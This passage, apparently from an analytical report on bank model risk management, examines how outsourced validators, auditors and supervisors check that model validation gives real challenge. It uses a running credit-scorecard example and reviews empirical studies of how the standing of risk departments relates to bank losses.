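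The research also counts against the usual way of bringing in outsiders. These researchers consider auditors compromised, even though they come from outside, because the company under review selects and pays them. A consultancy that validates a bank's scorecard is in the same position when the bank picks it and negotiates its fee. The MIT Sloan Management Review article therefore lists remedies that go beyond hiring outsiders, including having an external body, perhaps a government one, appoint auditors or set their fees, making companies change auditors periodically, and having government agencies conduct the audits.

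### From the contract to the closed finding

US supervisors have long accepted outside validators as a supplement to or substitute for a bank's own. The OCC (2000) observed in its guidance on model validation that the largest banks could often find independent reviewers in house and add external ones. By 2021 its handbook described validation by the bank's own staff, a third party, or both.

Suppose the bank hires a consultancy to validate its scorecard. In the 2011 guidance, which the deposit insurer, the FDIC (2024), also issued, the agencies wanted the bank and the consultancy to agree on a written scope of work. That scope can determine what the consultancy finds. If the bank asks only for a test of accuracy on last year's loans, it may send a file of 40,000 loans with no column showing which came from the online trial. The consultancy will then report that the scorecard performs as expected,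 as the validators who tested all the loans together did. If the scope includes the planned online use, the consultancy has to ask for the missing column. A manager who controls the scope can therefore narrow it to get a clean report, with little need to pressure anyone.

Access to code and data depends on who built the model. A bank can hand over everything for its own scorecard, though an outsider will need time to understand it. If the bank bought the scorecard, the supplier may refuse to reveal the code, the data or the method. The agencies suggested relying more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking in such cases. In a sensitivity analysis, the validator changes one input, such as income, and sees how the score changes. Benchmarking means comparing the score with another model's. The validator can also compare predictions with the bank's own results, which would reveal the 120 online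 defaults. But the validator would struggle to show why they happened without knowing whether the supplier had fitted the scorecard to checked incomes. The OCC warned bank managers not to take validation reports "at face value" and wanted them to understand what the validator could not examine.

A bank that outsources validation keeps control of the findings. In 2011 the agencies expected the bank to designate someone inside who could understand and evaluate the consultancy's work. This person had to verify that the consultancy had covered the agreed scope, track the issues it identified and make sure they were addressed. The agencies did not say where in the bank this person should work, or who should decide how serious a finding is.

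In practice this can leave the final decision to the bank. The consultancy might rate the online incomes as a high-severity finding and recommend a cut-off of 620. After it leaves, the bank's representative could lower the rating to medium, allow a year for repairs, and close the finding when the developer submits a memo. The consultancy might not hear about these changes.

The agencies also asked for a contingency plan in case the outside validator became unavailable or did unsatisfactory work. They wanted internal audit to review outside validations as rigorously as those by the bank's own staff. These expectations are hard to meet for a bank that outsources because it lacks expertise, since it still needs someone expert enough to judge the validator's work.

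In 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other agencies reduced most of this to a few lines. They now describe sound practice as overseeing outside work properly and integrating it into the bank's wider management of model risk, and they say banks benefit from defining roles clearly. They no longer mention a written scope, a designated person or a contingency plan. A bank that delegates the testing is still responsible for choosing practices that suit its risks.

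### Consultancies and repeat business

A consultancy that had no part in building a model has no mistakes of its own to hide in it. Its main conflict of interest is that it wants the bank to hire it again. Suppose it charges $80,000 per validation and does 30 a year for one bank, for $2.4 million in annual fees. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing this client by five percentage points, the consultancy loses $120,000 in expected fees over the next year, which is more than it earns from the report.

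A large firm can survive losing one bank as a client, but the loss may hurt the partner who manages that account. Moore and colleagues make this point about audit partners, and cite research showing that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. In an experiment described in Smith School of Business' *Auditors dilemma*, client pressure led highly experienced auditors to scrutinize aggressive accounting less. Some auditors also discount their first contract heavily to win later work, which makes losing the client early more costly. A consultancy could price its first validation the same way.

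The conflict is worse if the consultancy also builds models. It might validate a scorecard that it developed itself, or go easy on the bank's developers because they could hire it for their next project. The European Union's rule against developing and validating the same rating system addresses only the first risk. In the United States, the looser wording on independence since 2026 makes it easier for a bank to argue that separate teams within one consultancy are independent enough.

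Making consultancies declare their other contracts might not help much. According to Martin's summary of a later article, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued that investors cannot accurately allow for a conflict of interest that an auditor discloses, and that disclosure could increase the auditor's bias. A bank's committee would find it just as hard to decide how much to discount a clean report from a firm that hopes to build the next scorecard.

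### Audit firms and the bank's own auditor

The large accounting firms sell consulting as well as audits. By 1999, according to Moore and colleagues, services other than auditing brought in 66% of the major firms' revenue and 70% of their profits. Studies disagree about whether high consulting fees bias audits. A bank that hires an accounting firm other than its own auditor faces much the same conflicts as it would with any consultancy. US law, however, restricts what the bank's own auditor may do.

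Before 2002, the accounting profession's national association let auditors do a client's internal audit work if they performed no management functions. The Journal of Accountancy described research from 1999 in which people had more confidence in the auditor's independence when the firm used different staff for the external and internal audits. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, proposed banning auditors from selling their audit clients several consulting services, including outsourced internal audit. After heavy lobbying by the accounting firms, it settled for a weaker rule that mainly required companies to disclose the fees. The Enron and WorldCom scandals then led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bans auditors from providing certain other services to the public companies they audit.

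Section 201 of the act bars a bank's external auditor from also doing its internal audit, but does not mention model validation by name. An auditor that validates a bank's models could later be reviewing its own work. Suppose the scorecard's default estimates also help set the bank's reserve for loan losses, which appears in its published accounts. If the auditor's firm validated the scorecard, the audit team would later judge a figure that rests partly on that validation. The bank can avoid the problem by hiring another firm to validate the scorecard. Its auditor may still examine whether validation works as a control over financial reporting, which is different from carrying out the validation.

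Moore and colleagues think the act leaves auditors far from independent. The ban omits tax services, and the board that oversees auditors can grant exemptions case by case. The act also requires a change of lead audit partner every five years but not a change of firm. By contrast, Di Gabriele and Ojo, in *Objectivity and Independence*, suggest that section 201's treatment of outsourced internal audit may have been an overreaction that hinders companies and auditors.

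These rules are in tension with Canada's 2017 guideline, in which OSFI let banks without approved internal models rely on external auditors for validation. An auditor already knows such a bank's systems and would need less time to understand the data. A small bank may value this familiarity, even though it brings the risk of self-review.

### Suppliers who validate their own products

A scorecard supplier may give the bank a validation report along with the product, written either by its own staff or by an independent firm it hired. The independent firm's report is more credible, but the supplier still chose the firm, paid for the work and wants to make the sale.

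The agencies treated suppliers' tests as useful evidence but expected banks to validate their own use of the product. A supplier's report based on branch loans at 50 other banks might show that the scorecard was well built, but it would not show how the scorecard performs on this bank's online applicants, whose incomes nobody checks.

Banks often struggle to get even this evidence. ProSight's *Banks Push for Clarity on Outsourced Models* describes a 2025 survey in which only 38% of respondents rated their suppliers' technical descriptions as moderately good or better. In a newer survey, described in ProSight's *Professionals Assess Practice Under SR 11-7*, 61% said that suppliers fell short in explaining a model's theory and conceptual soundness, and many suppliers offered no independent validation of their products.

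In the same survey, 96% of respondents said their institutions had not ended any supplier relationships over model risk deficiencies in the past three years. Some suppliers may have fixed the problems in time. But if banks almost never drop suppliers over these deficiencies, suppliers have little to fear from a validator's criticism.

### Why banks outsource

Independence is only one reason banks give for using outsiders. About half of the 96 financial institutions in Deloitte's *Global Model Practice Survey 2014* (2014) outsourced some validation work. They cited temporary staff shortages, fresh knowledge of the industry or of modeling, and the independence of outside firms. Deloitte also found that institutions used outsiders less than in its 2011 survey. Deloitte has a financial risk consulting practice, so it had no obvious reason to report a decline that hadn't happened.

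Newer figures are higher, but they cover more than validation. In ProSight's 2025 survey, 70% of banks used third parties for developing, implementing or validating models. In the newer survey, 88% of respondents said their institutions outsourced some part of a model's life. A bank that buys a scorecard and validates it with its own staff counts in both figures, so they do not show that outsourced validation has grown since 2014.

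Staff shortages are probably still one reason banks outsource validation. *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, from the trade publication Risk.net, cites a 2026 study of 44 banks in which model risk teams were taking on a growing AI workload without more resources. Cost is another reason, especially for routine work. Another Risk.net article, *Outsourced model validation*, describes a plan by Crisil, a unit of Standard & Poor's, to build a shared service with HSBC and three other large European banks. The banks would no longer each have to repeat the same tests, but the article raises doubts about whether the service could work in practice, particularly for US banks.

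Some small banks may now need less outside help. The OCC clarified in 2025 that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. A bank that used to pay a consultancy for an annual review could buy one only when its model or its customers change.

### What an outsider improves and what an outsider weakens

Outside reviewers have better incentives in some respects. They do not depend on the head of lending for a promotion and will not have to share an office with the developer after the report. There is also some evidence that insiders struggle with dual roles. *The impact of audit reforms on objectivity during the performance of non-audit services* describes an experiment with internal and external auditors that raised doubts about the internal auditors' objectivity when they acted as consultants. But an outsider who wants another contract has a new reason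 to please the bank. A bank could weaken that reason by having its board appoint the consultancy for a fixed term, with no renewal and no other work. The bank would then lose the consultants just as they had come to understand its data.

Whether an outsider is the more competent reviewer depends on the fault. A consultant who has reviewed scorecards at 20 banks may have seen inflated online incomes several times and would look for them immediately. An employee is more likely to know that branches check payslips and the website does not. In 2011 the agencies told banks to weigh outsiders' added knowledge against their cost and the time they need to understand internal data and systems. Outsiders are therefore most useful for technically difficult models whose business is easy to explain, and least useful when the problem comes from a local practice that nobody has written down.

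Outside reviewers are usually weakest in influence. Consultants can't sit on the approval committee, and they often leave before the bank decides what to do. A respected firm's name may still help, particularly when insiders are deadlocked. Hughes's team settled the dispute between a bank's developers and its validators, but it had influence because the bank had asked it to decide. A consultancy with an ordinary contract has to rely on the influence of whoever receives its report.

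Research on internal audit provides weak evidence that outsourcing is associated with lower standing for the auditors. Jokipii and Di Melo (2019) cite Dickins and O'Reilly's finding that internal auditors were less likely to report to the board's audit committee at companies that outsourced more of the work. Outsourcing may not have caused this, since companies that care little about internal audit might both outsource it and keep it from reporting to the committee.

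An outside firm can also overrule its own reviewer before the client hears of the objection. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had a Professional Standards Group that was meant to hold its auditors to high standards. Moore and colleagues report that Andersen's top management overruled the group's recommendations on Enron. They called for legal protection for such groups, whose members work for the firm they check. A consultancy's analyst who finds the problem with online incomes may likewise have to persuade a partner who wants to keep the client before trying to persuade the bank.

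## How banks and examiners check that challenge is real

A bank can separate its validators from the business, hire skilled ones or bring in a consultancy, and its models may still be approved without real challenge. Its board and supervisors therefore need evidence that validators look for faults, find them and get them fixed, but much of that evidence comes from the validators themselves.

### Evidence of competence

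Qualifications are the easiest thing to check. In an October 2025 module of examination procedures, the FDIC suggested that examiners read validators' résumés and the contracts of outside firms. The OCC's 2021 handbook also had examiners ask whether validators knew the business that used the model, and whether any part of the work depended on a single employee.

A validator's working papers show what the validator did, which a résumé can't show. In *Lessons From Model Risk Management in Financial Institutions for Academic Research*, Alaghmandan and Streltchenko (2024), who both work for OSFI, describe the usual steps. Validators check the data and the theory, rebuild the model from its documentation, and try to reproduce the developer's results. If they find a material flaw, the developers revise the model and resubmit it for validation.

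Replication is good evidence of technical skill, but it could miss the main fault in the scorecard. A validator who rebuilt the scorecard from the branch loans would get exactly the developer's numbers, because staff had checked those incomes. To find the problem, the validator would have to ask whether branch borrowers resemble online applicants.

Staffing figures show whether validators have time to ask such questions. Suppose a bank has 400 models and fully validates each one every four years, so 100 are due each year. Its ten validators work 46 weeks a year, which gives them 4.6 weeks per model. If a careful validation takes one validator eight weeks, they can finish only about 57 a year, and the backlog grows by 43. If there is no backlog, the reviews are probably shallow. The OCC suggested that model risk reports count overdue validations and unvalidated models in use, but a bank can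 keep both numbers at zero by rushing.

### Evidence of incentives

The OCC had examiners check whether banks followed the 2011 advice to tie validators' pay and appraisals to the quality of their reviews. A bonus plan may reward quality on paper while the appraisals reward something else. If a manager praises a scorecard's validator mainly for meeting launch dates, the validator will notice that the dates matter more than the quality of the review. The reporting line shows who wrote the appraisal.

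The FDIC more bluntly asked its examiners to determine whether validators had a reason to withhold findings, whether developers or business staff had influenced the results, and whether the bank's culture put "undue pressure" on validators to pass models. Examiners can rarely answer these questions from documents alone, and would learn more by talking to validators in private, including some who have left the bank.

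One of the FDIC's tests can be checked against written records. The FDIC considers it a fundamental control that neither the business nor the developers may write or change the scope of a validation. If someone removed online loans from the scope, for example, earlier versions of the document should show who did it.

### Evidence of influence

Since 2011, the agencies had treated records of models being changed because of validation as evidence that validators had influence. The OCC added details that a bank could keep in its model inventory (the list of all its models), including restrictions on use, known faults, progress in fixing them and exceptions to policy. An examiner can compare these entries with what the bank does. For example, if the inventory lists a minimum score of 620 for online applicants, the lending system should refuse one who scores 610.

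Committee minutes show whether members discussed a finding before approving the model, and board papers show whether validators' concerns reached the board. The OCC thought good minutes would show that directors knew the facts, deliberated on significant issues, acted independently and challenged management when necessary.

### The OCC's procedures and what remains of them

Examiners who used the OCC handbook began with earlier examination reports, audit reports, minutes and lists of unresolved issues, then chose which procedures to apply. The OCC expected that they would seldom need all the procedures. Examiners read a sample of validation reports and checked whether validators had the authority to challenge developers and escalate findings. Where a validation had found significant problems, they checked whether the bank had prohibited the model or tightly limited its use.

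Examiners also looked at how well internal audit had judged the validators' objectivity, competence and standing. For the scorecard, an auditor might read the validator's bonus plan, appraisals and past reports, and the examiner would then review the auditor's work.

Another procedure asked whether risk staff told senior management and the board about "differences in risk opinion" with business units. Examiners could check this by comparing the validation file with the board papers. Suppose the file shows that the validator wanted a cut-off of 620 and the head of lending wanted 600, but the disagreement doesn't appear in the board papers. Someone may have settled it properly at a lower level or kept it from the board, and the examiner can ask the validator and the head of lending which happened.

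Finally, examiners checked that the bank tracked its findings and management's responses, and that someone had verified the fixes. They rated the bank's model risk management strong, satisfactory, insufficient or weak.

The handbook ended with 19 pages of yes-or-no questions and a note that a negative answer might indicate higher risk. One question was whether validators had any responsibility for the model or "any stake" in whether it passed. The right answer to that question is no, so an examiner who only counted negative answers would have wrongly treated the validators' independence as a sign of higher risk.

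When the OCC withdrew the handbook in April 2026, it named no new examination procedures in its bulletin and mentioned only a planned request for information about model risk and banks' use of AI. The OCC's November 2026 framework is for generative and agentic systems, so it probably does not provide the missing procedures for an ordinary scorecard.

In the 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC still say that documentation can help a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions. They still describe a role for internal audit, but only "in cases where" it is part of a bank's model risk management. They don't mention a bank's board of directors, so the expectation that risk staff report disagreements to the board is no longer in the guidance.

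Banks may continue these practices by choice. Charles River Associates (2026), a consultancy, still wants audits to check whether validators have the expertise, independence and standing to force repairs. It sees auditors moving away from technical retesting, although the 2011 guidance had already instructed them not to duplicate validation.

The FDIC's module may also still be in effect. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) rescinds the agency's adoption of the 2011 text but does not mention the module. The module cites that text, but it also relies on general safety and soundness standards, which require internal controls and internal audit.

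### The record of one finding

A good record lets a stranger follow a finding from the validator's first draft to the repaired model. For the online incomes, it might look like this:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Date raised | September 14, in the validator's draft report |
| Finding | The scorecard predicted 60 defaults on 2,000 online trial loans, and 120 occurred. Nobody checks online incomes |
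| Severity | High in the draft, high in the final report |
| Owner's reply | September 21. The head of lending accepts the numbers, suspects that the trial attracted unusual customers, and agrees to a refit by February |
| Restriction | Online cut-off of 620 from the launch on October 12 until closure |
| Change made | February 15. The developer refits the scorecard on 1,000 of the trial loans and treats unchecked incomes separately |
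| Retest | March 1. On the other 1,000 trial loans, which the validator had held back, the new scorecard predicts 59 defaults, and 61 occurred |
| Closure | March 8. The head of validation closes the finding, and the online cut-off returns to 600 on the new scores |
| Later check | Compare predicted and actual defaults on the first 5,000 online loans once they are a year old |

The retest is convincing because the developer never saw those 1,000 loans. A gap of two defaults is also well within what chance would produce, since the standard deviation is about 7.5 defaults. The FDIC wanted a validator or an independent third party to confirm each repair, and here the person who made the change did not close the finding.

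The restriction matters as much as the repair because almost five months pass between the launch and the closure. In the earlier example, an online cut-off of 600 cost the bank about $3.6 million a year, or about $1.5 million over five months. Without a restriction, the bank could lose that much even if the record had every date and signature in place.

### How people game the measures

Bank staff can distort all of this evidence, often without lying. If a bank sets a target for the number of findings, a validator can meet it by reporting trivial faults, such as undefined abbreviations and missing page numbers. People will argue about which findings are serious if the bank counts only those.

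That argument often matters more than the finding itself. The FDIC's module describes banks that rate findings as low, medium or high and grade models as pass, conditional pass or fail, sometimes linking the two directly. Suppose one high finding fails a model and a medium one allows a conditional pass. The validator sends the head of lending a draft that rates the finding on online incomes as high. The head of lending offers to start the refit immediately if the rating drops to medium. The validator gets the repair, the launch stays on schedule, and both may think they acted sensibly. But the committee sees only a medium finding, so it has less reason to insist on a cut-off of 620 until the refit is done.

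The FDIC told examiners to check that nobody had adjusted the severity of a finding so that a model could pass, and that every conditional pass came with specific conditions. They can do this only if the bank keeps its drafts, so it should save each version and record the reason for every change. Validators should still be free to show drafts to developers, who often correct real misunderstandings.

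Deadlines are easy to manipulate too. A model owner can ask for more time, or persuade someone to close the finding because there is a plan to fix it. If the validator raises the same fault next year as a new finding, it gets a new deadline and never appears as overdue. The FDIC therefore asked how banks treat repeat findings, since these might lower a model's grade.

A restriction of 20,000 online loans may look good in the inventory, but it has no practical effect if the lending division plans to make only 15,000. A bank can also hire validators with doctorates but give them only a week per model, or tie their bonuses to quality but measure it by asking model owners how satisfied they are. Access to the board may consist of ten minutes a year, with slides that the chief risk officer has edited.

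Minutes are particularly hard to interpret, because the person writing them can copy from a list of what good minutes contain. "Members challenged the income assumption at length" could describe an hour's argument or two polite questions. Minutes are more useful if they record who asked what, how it was answered and what the committee changed. An examiner can also compare each proposal with the decision that followed. If no proposal has changed in two years, either the debate has no effect or the real debate happens before the meeting.

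### Measures that are harder to game

Changes made before approval are better evidence, because the model owner has to give something up to make them and they leave records outside the validator's files. The OCC wanted a detailed history of each model's versions, with the reasons, tests and approvals for every change. An auditor can run the version the developer submitted and the version the bank approved on the same applicants, then count the decisions that differ. Correcting a label changes no decisions, whereas the cut-off of 620 in the earlier example turns away 4,000 online applicants a year.

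Developers could still leave an obvious mistake for the validator to find, or credit the validator with a change they had already planned. The measure also undervalues early advice. If a validator hears of the online plan in February and gets the bank to collect payslips, there may be nothing left to correct in September. The bank should log that advice and count from the first version the validator saw.

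The record of faults found later is even harder to manipulate, because someone other than the validator usually finds them. The FDIC had examiners record whether they found any critical faults that validators had missed. Auditors, customers and unexpected losses can reveal others.

These faults are better evidence about a team than about one person. In the earlier illustration, with serious faults in 20 of 100 models, the better validators missed four and the weaker ones 12. Even if only half of the missed faults ever surface, the difference is two against six, which should become clear over a few years. But one validator who reviews ten models will meet only about two serious faults, so bonuses based on one year's misses would mostly reward luck. A weak validator with a 40% chance of catching each fault will catch both 16% of the time, and a strong one with an 80% chance will miss at least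 one 36% of the time.

The evidence also arrives late, and people can blame the losses on a weak economy. The branch loans rule out that explanation for the scorecard, but many models have no such comparison group.

A bank can get an earlier estimate by asking a second validator to repeat a few reviews without seeing the first reports. Suppose the first validator found 12 faults in five models, the second finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The first validator caught six of the second's 10, or 60%. If that rate holds for all faults, the models contain about 20. The two validators found 16 between them, so about four remain undetected. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations.

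The calculation assumes that the validators work independently and that no fault is much harder to spot than the others. If some faults are hard for everyone to spot, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate of how many faults remain unfound will be too low.

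## Whether the place of the validators in the bank changes results

Supporters of separation and supporters of rigor disagree partly about whether validators find more faults, or get more of them fixed, when they work further from the business. Direct evidence is scarce. The most careful statistical studies examine whole risk departments, of which validators are only a small part.

### Risk officers' standing and extreme losses

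In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Journal of Finance, 2013), Ellul and Yerramilli asked whether US banks with stronger risk departments had smaller extreme losses. They studied 72 listed bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

They used annual reports and other filings to collect six facts about each company for each year from 1994 to 2009. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five highest-paid executives, and how their pay (without stock and options) compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board committee that oversees risk: whether any of its independent directors had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee that year.

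They combined these facts into a single score, the risk management index, using principal component analysis. This method gives the most weight to facts that tend to occur together, so the researchers did not have to choose the weights themselves. Some pay data were missing because companies must disclose pay only for their top five executives. If the risk officer was not among the five, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed pay just below that of the fifth executive. This probably overstates some risk officers' standing and makes an effect harder to detect.

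Their main measure of risk, *tail risk*, is the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (12 or 13 days). It averaged 4.7% across all companies and years. After adjusting for size, profitability, bad loans and other characteristics, they found that a company whose index was one standard deviation higher had 5.4% less tail risk the following year, which would reduce the average fall from 4.7% to about 4.4%. When they compared each company only with itself in other years, the reduction was 13.2%, which would bring the fall to about 4.1%.

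Companies whose index averaged one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had 10.6% less tail risk and an 89% higher return on assets during the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. The second percentage is large partly because profits were so low in those years. Companies with higher scores also had fewer bad loans and better stock returns. In normal years the link with profits was weaker, and there was no link with stock returns.

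The pattern held for some companies but not all. Citigroup, which needed a government rescue in 2008, had a low pre-crisis score of 0.48, compared with 1.18 for JPMorgan Chase. But Wachovia scored 0.83, above the 2006 average of 0.66, and nearly collapsed before Wells Fargo bought it.

The results also depend on how one adjusts for company size. Large companies tend to have both higher scores and higher tail risk, and over the whole period the unadjusted correlation between the two is close to zero. In a working paper, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) reported that companies with high scores held fewer risky mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives. In the published version, neither result holds once they account for the very largest companies having disproportionately more of both.

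### Whether cautious banks choose strong risk officers

A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also appoint a powerful risk officer, who then gets credit for the bank's caution. Ellul and Yerramilli call this the business model channel. A bank might also strengthen its risk department because it plans to take more risk, and the added risk would hide any benefit of the stronger department.

To see which was more common, the researchers looked at what companies did after Russia's 1998 debt default hurt bank shares around the world. If companies chose their controls to match their risks, the ones that did worst in 1998 should have strengthened their controls most. But their controls scored lower than other companies' from 1999 to 2009 and did not improve any faster. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly stable and shapes both its losses and its risk department, which is the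 problem the researchers had to solve.

Comparing each company with itself controls for caution that stays constant, but not for a company becoming more cautious, for example under a new chief executive who appoints a strong risk officer and sells risky assets in the same year. To address this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, something that affects a company's index but should not otherwise affect its losses. They chose the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 at other companies of similar size. Companies whose peers had strengthened their risk departments later had higher scores, and the part of the score predicted by their peers' rise was still associated with lower tail risk.

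These estimates are less certain, since they are significant only at the 10% level. The instrument also varies almost entirely between ten size groups. Although the researchers adjusted for size, anything else that affected large and small companies differently after 2000 could produce the same pattern.

A further test allowed for the possibility that past losses affect both the index and current risk. It again linked a higher index to lower tail risk, but the estimate is hard to believe. It implies that a one-standard-deviation increase in the index would cut average tail risk by about 58%, more than four times the largest earlier estimate. The check on the test's instruments also gave a p-value of 1.000, which econometricians often take as a sign that there are too many instruments for the check to work.

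Ellul and Yerramilli seem right to conclude only that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot explain the whole result. Their evidence makes it more likely that strong risk departments restrain banks, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### What the index measures

None of the six facts shows where validators work in the bank. A bank could have a well-paid chief risk officer and an active risk committee while its scorecard's validator reports to the head of lending. The researchers came closest to measuring a reporting line in an alternative index with a seventh fact, whether the main risk committee of managers reported to the board instead of the chief executive. The results were similar, but a combined index cannot show the effect of that one fact.

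Most of the facts in the study describe a risk officer's standing, which has more to do with influence than with separation. A risk officer among the five highest-paid executives is probably hard to ignore, but may owe that pay to the chief executive's goodwill. The study is therefore at least as much evidence for the agencies' 2011 view that challenge needs stature as it is for separate reporting lines.

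The researchers also tested the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of board oversight separately. During the crisis, higher relative pay was associated mainly with better profits, and better oversight with lower tail risk and fewer bad loans. Over the longer period, neither was significantly linked to tail risk when the researchers compared each company with itself over time. These results give a bank no reason to expect the full effect from raising its risk officer's pay alone.

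Ellul and Yerramilli cite earlier research by Keys and colleagues that is closer to the scorecard. Among mortgage lenders, loans defaulted less often if the lender's risk manager received a larger share of the top five executives' pay. A validator can affect loan defaults, but this research too measures a senior manager's power rather than a validator's position.

Lower risk is also an imperfect measure of good work. Stulz (2014), in *Governance, Risk Management, and Risk-Taking in Banks*, argues that a risk department should remove risks that bring no reward and help the bank take profitable ones up to a level that suits its business, rather than reduce total risk for its own sake. He warns that risk managers who act as policemen come to be seen as obstacles, which makes them less effective.

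The point applies even more to validators, because their job is to make models accurate. In the earlier example, the validator who raises the cut-off for online applicants reduces the bank's risk, while the one who corrects the score for newly qualified nurses lets the bank lend more. Both improve the scorecard, but a measure based on share prices might count only the first as a success. The higher profits that Ellul and Yerramilli found are some evidence that strong risk departments were not simply blocking good business.

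### When the law required a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US banking reform after the crisis, made a better test possible. It required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Companies just above a threshold had to comply whether or not they were cautious, so they could be compared with similar companies just below it that did not have to.

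In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues used these thresholds to compare changes in risk at companies the law affected with those at companies it did not, and to look for a jump in risk at the thresholds. They concluded that having a risk committee or a chief risk officer had no causal effect on bank risk.

This deals with the problem of cautious banks more convincingly than Ellul and Yerramilli could. But the law required only that the committee and the officer exist. It could not make a chief executive listen to them or pay the officer well. Every company in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, so by then having one could not explain any differences between them. The years after 2010 also had no crisis like that of 2008, when a strong risk officer might have made the most difference.

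The two studies are therefore compatible if a risk officer's standing matters and the job title alone does not. Ellul and Yerramilli's main alternative hypothesis was similar, that banks appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors and give them no real power. If so, a rule that moves validators to another part of the bank may achieve little by itself.

Gontarek and Belghitar's *Risk governance* reports more favorable results for a different practice. US bank holding companies whose boards adopted risk appetite practices, which set how much risk the bank is willing to take, performed better and had lower tail risk. This is an association and may not be causal, because boards that take such limits seriously may differ from other boards in many ways.

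### Where validators work, according to Deloitte

Deloitte's 2014 survey included questions about validators. Deloitte's member firms around the world selected practitioners at 96 large financial institutions, who answered more than 50 questions online between the second half of 2013 and early 2014. The respondents worked in model development, validation, risk management, model approval and internal audit. Banks employed 56% of them and insurers 34%.

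Validation took place within risk management at 90% of the banks and 60% of the insurers. The other institutions placed it in areas such as internal audit or finance. Validation was centralized at 82% of the banks and 67% of the insurers.

Deloitte found no relation between which area performed validation and how often validators advised rejection or major repairs. The sample is too small for a supporter of the 2026 guidance to use this as evidence that structure does not matter. About 54 respondents worked at banks, so only about five of those banks can have placed validation outside risk management. Even if 70% of all banks with validators inside risk management had at least one report advising rejection or major repairs, and only 40% of all other banks did, a sample of five of the other banks would include three or more with such a report 32% of the time. The two groups would then look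 much alike.

Rejection rates are also an ambiguous measure, because excellent validators and weak ones can have the same rate. Early advice from validators makes rejections rarer, and developers who expect a strict validator may submit better models.

Insurers with centralized validation tended to have clearer rules. Among insurers with decentralized validation, 42% of respondents said that the institution did not adequately define and document people's roles, compared with 9% where validation was centralized. The business owner or user of a model could give final approval at 67% of the decentralized insurers, compared with 32% of all insurers and 4% of banks. The figures for decentralized insurers probably come from about ten firms, and decentralized validation and unclear rules may both be typical of firms that had only recently begun to validate models.

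All these answers come from people describing their own institutions. Respondents who worked in validation consistently rated its value to the business higher than their colleagues did, so the answers depended partly on whom Deloitte asked. Deloitte also selected the participants instead of drawing them at random.

### What European inspectors found

Inspectors avoid some of these problems because they look at the work themselves. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes a five-year project that began in 2016, with 200 on-site investigations at 65 large banks. The inspectors recorded more than 5,800 findings (faults in a bank's models or controls), about 30% of them high-severity.

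The ECB separately reviewed the general arrangements for credit risk models at 55 of the banks, using documents, questionnaires and short visits. It classed breaches of existing rules as findings, and practices that did not match its own guide as deviations.

| Subject | Findings | Deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | 14 | 88 |
| Management of model changes | 7 | 89 |
| Internal governance | 4 | 98 |
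| Use of models | 2 | 132 |
| All subjects, including those not shown | 45 | 639 |

Validation accounted for 31% of the findings, more than any other subject, but only 14% of the deviations. The ECB wrote that banks "often" lacked appropriate validation analyses or adequate thresholds for test results, and that "in some cases" their organization did not ensure validators' independence, so weak testing was apparently more common than a failure to ensure independence. Every investigation of counterparty credit risk models produced at least one finding on validation or governance, and in 60% of cases these were of high severity.

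The investigations also show that serious faults often survive internal validation. In models for loans to households and small businesses, inspectors found at least one high-severity fault in the estimates of default probability in 67% of investigations, and in the estimates of how much the bank loses when a borrower defaults in 95%. Where nearly every bank has a serious fault, the validators' place in the bank cannot explain much about which banks have one, though it might affect how many faults each bank has.

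Not all of these findings were validators' failures. The ECB acknowledged that some reflected unclear guidance or different national readings of the rules, so a validator may have correctly applied a standard that the ECB later rejected. The ECB also thought that modeling choices contributed more to unexplained differences in banks' capital requirements than the arrangements covered by its general review, which include validation, but said it could not demonstrate this.

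The ECB already has records of which banks' validators lacked independence and how many severe faults its inspectors found in each bank's models. It could compare the two, adjusting for each bank's size and types of model, to see whether banks whose validators lacked independence had more severe faults. But those banks may also be badly run in other ways, so the comparison could not show that the lack of independence caused the faults.

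### A study of validators themselves

An experiment would be more convincing. Several banks could randomly assign validators either to a manager who also oversees developers or to one who does not, then give both groups models with planted faults. The researchers would record how many serious faults each group reported, how severely it rated them, and how many the bank corrected before approval. The first two measures would show whether separation changes what validators find and report, and the third would show whether it changes their influence.

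Planting faults in models would make the experiment feasible. If separated validators report 80% of serious faults and the others report 65%, researchers would need about 135 faults in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Without planted faults, they would need about 675 models per group at the earlier illustrative rate of 20 faulty models in every 100, and they would not know about faults that everyone missed. Either way, they would need dozens of validators, because one careless person could miss many faults. The experiment should last at least a year, so that each validator goes through a performance review and a bonus decision under the assigned manager.

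Banks may not agree to this, since it means reorganizing staff at random. If some US banks now move their validators closer to developers under the 2026 guidance and others leave them where they are, researchers could compare how many serious faults auditors and examiners later find at each group of banks, before and after the moves. This evidence would be weaker, because the banks that move their validators may be the ones that already disliked being challenged. A supervisor could avoid this problem by introducing a rule on reporting lines at different banks on randomly chosen dates.

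## Whether pay and careers change what reviewers report

Moving a validator to a different manager achieves little if the validator's bonus or next job still depends on the lending division. The best evidence comes from studies of auditors, rating analysts and loan officers, whose work only partly resembles validation.

### A trader and a risk manager

In *Financial Risk Management*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009) used a small mathematical model to work out when an independent risk manager can stop a trader from taking bad risks. The trader proposes one of two assets, and the risk manager approves or blocks the purchase.

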